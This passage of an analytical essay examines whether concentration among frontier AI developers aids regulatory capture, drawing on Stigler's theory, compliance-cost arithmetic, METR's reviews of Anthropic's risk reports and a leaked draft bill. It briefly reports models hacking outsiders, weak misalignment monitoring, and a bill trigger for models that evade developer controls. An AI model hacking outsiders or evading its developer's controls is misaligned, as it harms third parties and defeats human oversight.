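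Some developers, such as Google, already depend less on others because they own more of the supply chain. The HHI, the usual measure of concentration, doesn't capture this kind of integration. If a cloud company that trained no models bought a developer that owned no data centres, the HHI would stay the same in both markets, but the developer would lose an independent supplier that could have refused to work with it.

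## Can large developers steer their overseers?

When a government gains power over AI developers or their suppliers, those companies have a reason to influence how officials use that power. If they steer regulation toward their own interests, this is called regulatory capture. If capture is easier when the firms are few and large, market concentration could weaken oversight even though it leaves a regulator fewer companies to inspect.

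### What an industry wants from the state

George Stigler, who devised the survivor test, also wrote the classic account of capture. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but readers have come to identify the article with the idea.

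Stigler asked why a powerful industry would want rules when it could ask for money. American limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, while a direct payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the oil industry. But refiners would have had to share a payment with every newcomer. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

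An industry may also want rules that hold back substitutes for its product. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. A developer that sells access to closed models might similarly gain from rules that make publishing weights expensive.

### Why a few firms organise more easily

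A company benefits from a favourable law whether or not it helped to pay for the campaign, so each company has a reason to let the others pay. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that compact groups of producers overcome this problem more easily than large, scattered groups of consumers.

Suppose a safety law would cost developers $1 billion and save 300 million people an average of $10 each in expected harm, or $3 billion in total. A $50 million campaign that raised the chance of defeating the law by 20 percentage points would be worth $200 million to the industry. With five equal developers, each would gain $40 million for a $10 million contribution. They could agree on this in one meeting, and all would notice if one of them didn't pay. With 200 equal developers, each would gain $1 million for a $250,000 contribution, and it would be much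 easier for one to contribute nothing. The public has more at stake than the industry, but the campaign would cost the average person only $2 in expected harm, too little to justify spending an evening reading the bill.

Having few developers makes inspection easier for regulators, but it also makes lobbying easier for the developers. Stigler wrote that it was only a plausible conjecture that more concentrated industries can invest more in a campaign for legislation, and that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave.

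### Compliance cost as a barrier to entry

Some costs of obeying a rule, such as writing a safety plan or hiring an auditor, vary little with a developer's size. If this compliance cost is G, it adds to the fixed cost F, and the spending on customers needed to reach minimum efficient scale (MES) rises to

c × MES = (F + G)/k

The table shows the effect of a $50 million compliance cost on two hypothetical developers, with the same 10 per cent margin as before.

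| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of developing models | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Cost of serving customers | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Increase in total cost | 0.3% | 17% |
| Serving cost needed for MES, before the rule | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| Serving cost needed for MES, after the rule | $50.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The large developer might welcome the rule, because it can easily absorb the cost and its small competitor may not survive. But a rule can favor large firms even if nobody has captured the regulator. Conversable Economist (2022) cites two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: American drug approval, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which made banking safer but drove out many smaller banks.

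Compliance costs are unlikely to be what keeps newcomers out of frontier training. Anthropic spends about $9 billion or more a year on research compute, and a $50 million compliance cost would be less than 1 per cent of that. The burden would fall mainly on developers behind the frontier.

A revenue exemption removes most of this problem. If the duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, as California's stricter ones do, the small developer in the table pays nothing and its MES doesn't change. But a developer with just under $500 million in revenue would have to pay $50 million as soon as it crossed the threshold, so growing would reduce its profit unless its revenue passed $550 million, or a higher figure to cover the cost of serving the extra customers. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

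Anthropic published a framework for regulation in June 2026 that also exempts small developers. It would cover a company that has used more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model and has either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. The research spending threshold would include a well-funded newcomer that had no product yet. In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese commentary on the company's proposals, 陈 (2026) counts only five companies that currently qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

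The same commentary accuses Anthropic of making entry absurdly expensive for latecomers. That is hard to believe given the thresholds, because a newcomer without sales would be exempt until it spent $1 billion a year on research, and a $50 million compliance cost would then add at most 5 per cent to that spending. The more serious drawback, as with California's revenue test, is that the rules would not cover capable followers that fall below the thresholds.

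### What developers let overseers see

An honest overseer can still reach the conclusion a developer prefers if it has seen only the developer's evidence. The best record of how this works is in the dealings between Anthropic and METR, the nonprofit evaluator that now has staff inside the company.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms that predated the embedded arrangement. Anthropic could redact or veto their review but did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments.

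METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment from the evidence in the report, and it was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

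Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily help the public learn more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Evaluators saw extensive non-public data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check how well the evidence supports them.

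Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Withholding that information may serve safety, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive influenced a given redaction. A government inspector with a legal right to the evidence and a duty to keep it secret could check the conclusions without publishing the methods.

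The developer also writes the standard it has to meet. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous edition. No outside body had to approve these revisions, although a revision can make a threshold clearer or stricter.

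METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

Gyges (2026) nevertheless answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR also discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's independence therefore depends largely on the character of its staff and on Anthropic's willingness to tolerate criticism, though none of this shows that METR has softened a finding.

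Market concentration makes it riskier for evaluators to criticize developers, because evaluators need access to frontier models. If one of five developers shuts an evaluator out, the evaluator loses a fifth of the developers it can work with, compared with a fiftieth if there were fifty. Evaluators could therefore be more blunt in a less concentrated market.

Even with better access, auditors would lack a standard to audit against and would have to rely on judgement, often the developer's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

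Developers sometimes disclose embarrassing facts. Anthropic revealed in a risk report that, for eleven months ending in April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not covered some contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to the gap after most press coverage had focused on misalignment. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the gap, but it did so four months after the gap had closed.

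Lawmakers depend on developers' accounts too. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which its models had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, but later retreated from that explanation. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei replied that the company could have handled the matter better.

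### When a government needs the developer

A government may hesitate to restrain a company whose models it needs. Suppose one developer's models are worth $20 billion a year to the armed forces and the tax office, and a rival's models would be worth $18 billion a year doing the same work. Suspending the first developer would cost the government $2 billion a year, or the full $20 billion if there were no rival. A government that expected $5 billion a year of harm from leaving the models running would therefore suspend them only if the rival existed.

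If a government relies on AI for economic growth, being able to switch from one developer to a close rival doesn't help it limit the whole industry. Lenders and suppliers with money at risk would probably also object to a long suspension.

There is little evidence so far that governments' dependence on a large developer has protected it. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an order restricting Anthropic's two latest models, even though American security agencies had been testing what such models could do. Amodei also counts a clash with the US Department of War among the decisions that have cost his company money. A government that buys a lot of AI can pressure its suppliers as well as be pressured by them. But both cases involve the same developer and administration, and a government that relied more heavily on AI might behave differently.

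### Lobbying over particular bills

To demonstrate that a company captured officials rather than just lobbied them, one would have to show that they changed a rule because of the company's influence, and that the change served the company at the public's expense. The fullest evidence from 2026 concerns a federal bill that Anthropic drafted.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the draft, which Politico obtained in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had evaded its developer's controls. California uses similar figures to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for,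 but the draft would use them to limit when the government can act. As 陈 notes, no AI incident disclosed by companies or governments would have met the test.

The Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal judge for an order, and no other part of the federal government could halt a frontier model on its own authority. Depending on the wording, this might have ruled out an order like the one Anthropic received in June. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside assessment and incident reports.

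In return, developers would have to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and submit to periodic evaluation. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. On its own, that condition wouldn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time.

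Critics disagreed about how weak the draft was. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He also thought the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace.

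Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published framework written as a bill, and that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that Congress learned from the draft how little the company would settle for. Cimino's account, if accurate, also shows how a developer can gain influence without pressing for it, since few people outside the industry know enough to write such a bill and congressional staff therefore ask a company that would have to obey it.

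The leak of Anthropic's draft AI safety bill put the company, which has a reputation for safety, on the defensive, as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. Within four days of Politico's story, Anthropic had promised to revise the text, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Congress had not adopted the draft, so the episode is clear evidence of lobbying but not of capture. The backlash depended on the leak, though, so a quieter campaign might have met less resistance.

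The evidence on state laws is thinner. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's 2025 transparency law than the one that passed, and that other interested parties weakened the bill. If his account of his own company is right, a large developer can also push for stricter rules. Lobbying may help explain the amendments that brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law, but the governor may simply have wanted to spare companies two different sets of rules.

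Large developers don't always lobby for the same thing. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic supports export controls on AI chips, while OpenAI has stopped supporting them. When the companies disagree, each has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, and officials are less likely to hear only one side.

### Many small firms can do it too

In Stigler's evidence, regulation doesn't always favour large companies. When the United States divided its oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, and the largest received 3.8 per cent. He thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms, because politicians care about votes as well as money.

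He also examined occupations such as barbers, nurses and lawyers, whose members mostly had little power individually but had persuaded states to require a licence to work. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had more members or if more of them lived in big cities. His results only weakly supported this. Over half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and when he compared occupations, neither size nor concentration in cities was related to licensing.

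In AI, France and Germany similarly sought a higher EU compute threshold to benefit local companies. Breaking up the frontier developers would therefore not remove the danger of capture, though it might change which companies benefit.

ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of Stigler's article, and Peltzman also prefers a less absolute version of the article's thesis. Some regulation protects the public, and a regulator's independence probably depends on more than the number of firms.

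### Who can pay for the harm?

Large developers have one clear advantage for an overseer, because they have more to lose. The economist Steven Shavell used the term "judgment-proof problem" for the fact that a firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. The most a firm can lose in court over an accident is the harm done or its total assets, whichever is smaller.

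Suppose a $10 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, preventing $50 million of expected harm. A developer with $10 billion in assets would take it, because its expected liability would fall by the same $50 million. A developer with $1 billion in assets would not, because it can't pay out more than it has, so its expected liability would fall by only $5 million. The precaution pays only for a developer with assets of at least $2 billion.

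Even the largest developers are judgment-proof for the worst accidents, meaning they could not pay the full damages. If an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, cutting its probability by half a percentage point is worth $5 billion to society but only $500 million to a developer with $100 billion. Revenue is also a poor guide to what a company could pay, because after a disaster suppliers with long contracts would compete with the victims for whatever money remained.

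A valuable reputation gives a large developer another reason to prevent accidents, but mainly those that would harm its customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that market pressure does less to prevent accidents that harm people who never bought the product. A serious accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so the developer responsible would bear only part of that loss.

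Compulsory insurance could restore some of the missing incentive. If the developer with $1 billion had to insure against the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. The developer would then save $50 million in premiums by spending $10 million on the precaution, provided the insurer can check that the developer has taken it.

However, the premium brings back the barrier to entry. A $50 million premium would affect the small developer in the earlier table just as the $50 million compliance cost did, unless its models were less dangerous and its premium therefore lower. But the premium reflects a risk to other people, so society may be better off without some of the entry it prevents.

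Insurance can also weaken a developer's incentive to avoid accidents, because the insurer will pay for them. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (which did not fund the research), acknowledges that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win market share, or encouraged clients to complete checklists instead of reducing risk. The expectation of a government bailout, which Trout calls charity hazard, weakens the incentive further. This expectation is likely to be strongest among the developers a government depends on most.

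Trout prefers a single specialist insurer that covers a few major developers against catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. No developer could rely on a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Members of a mutual share one another's losses, so each would have a reason to make sure the others were careful, and in a small group they could monitor one another closely. But the developers would also own the body that inspected them, and might agree to be lenient with one another or set terms that newcomers couldn't meet. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to form without a legal mandate, so lawmakers would have to write its rules while the same few developers lobbied them.
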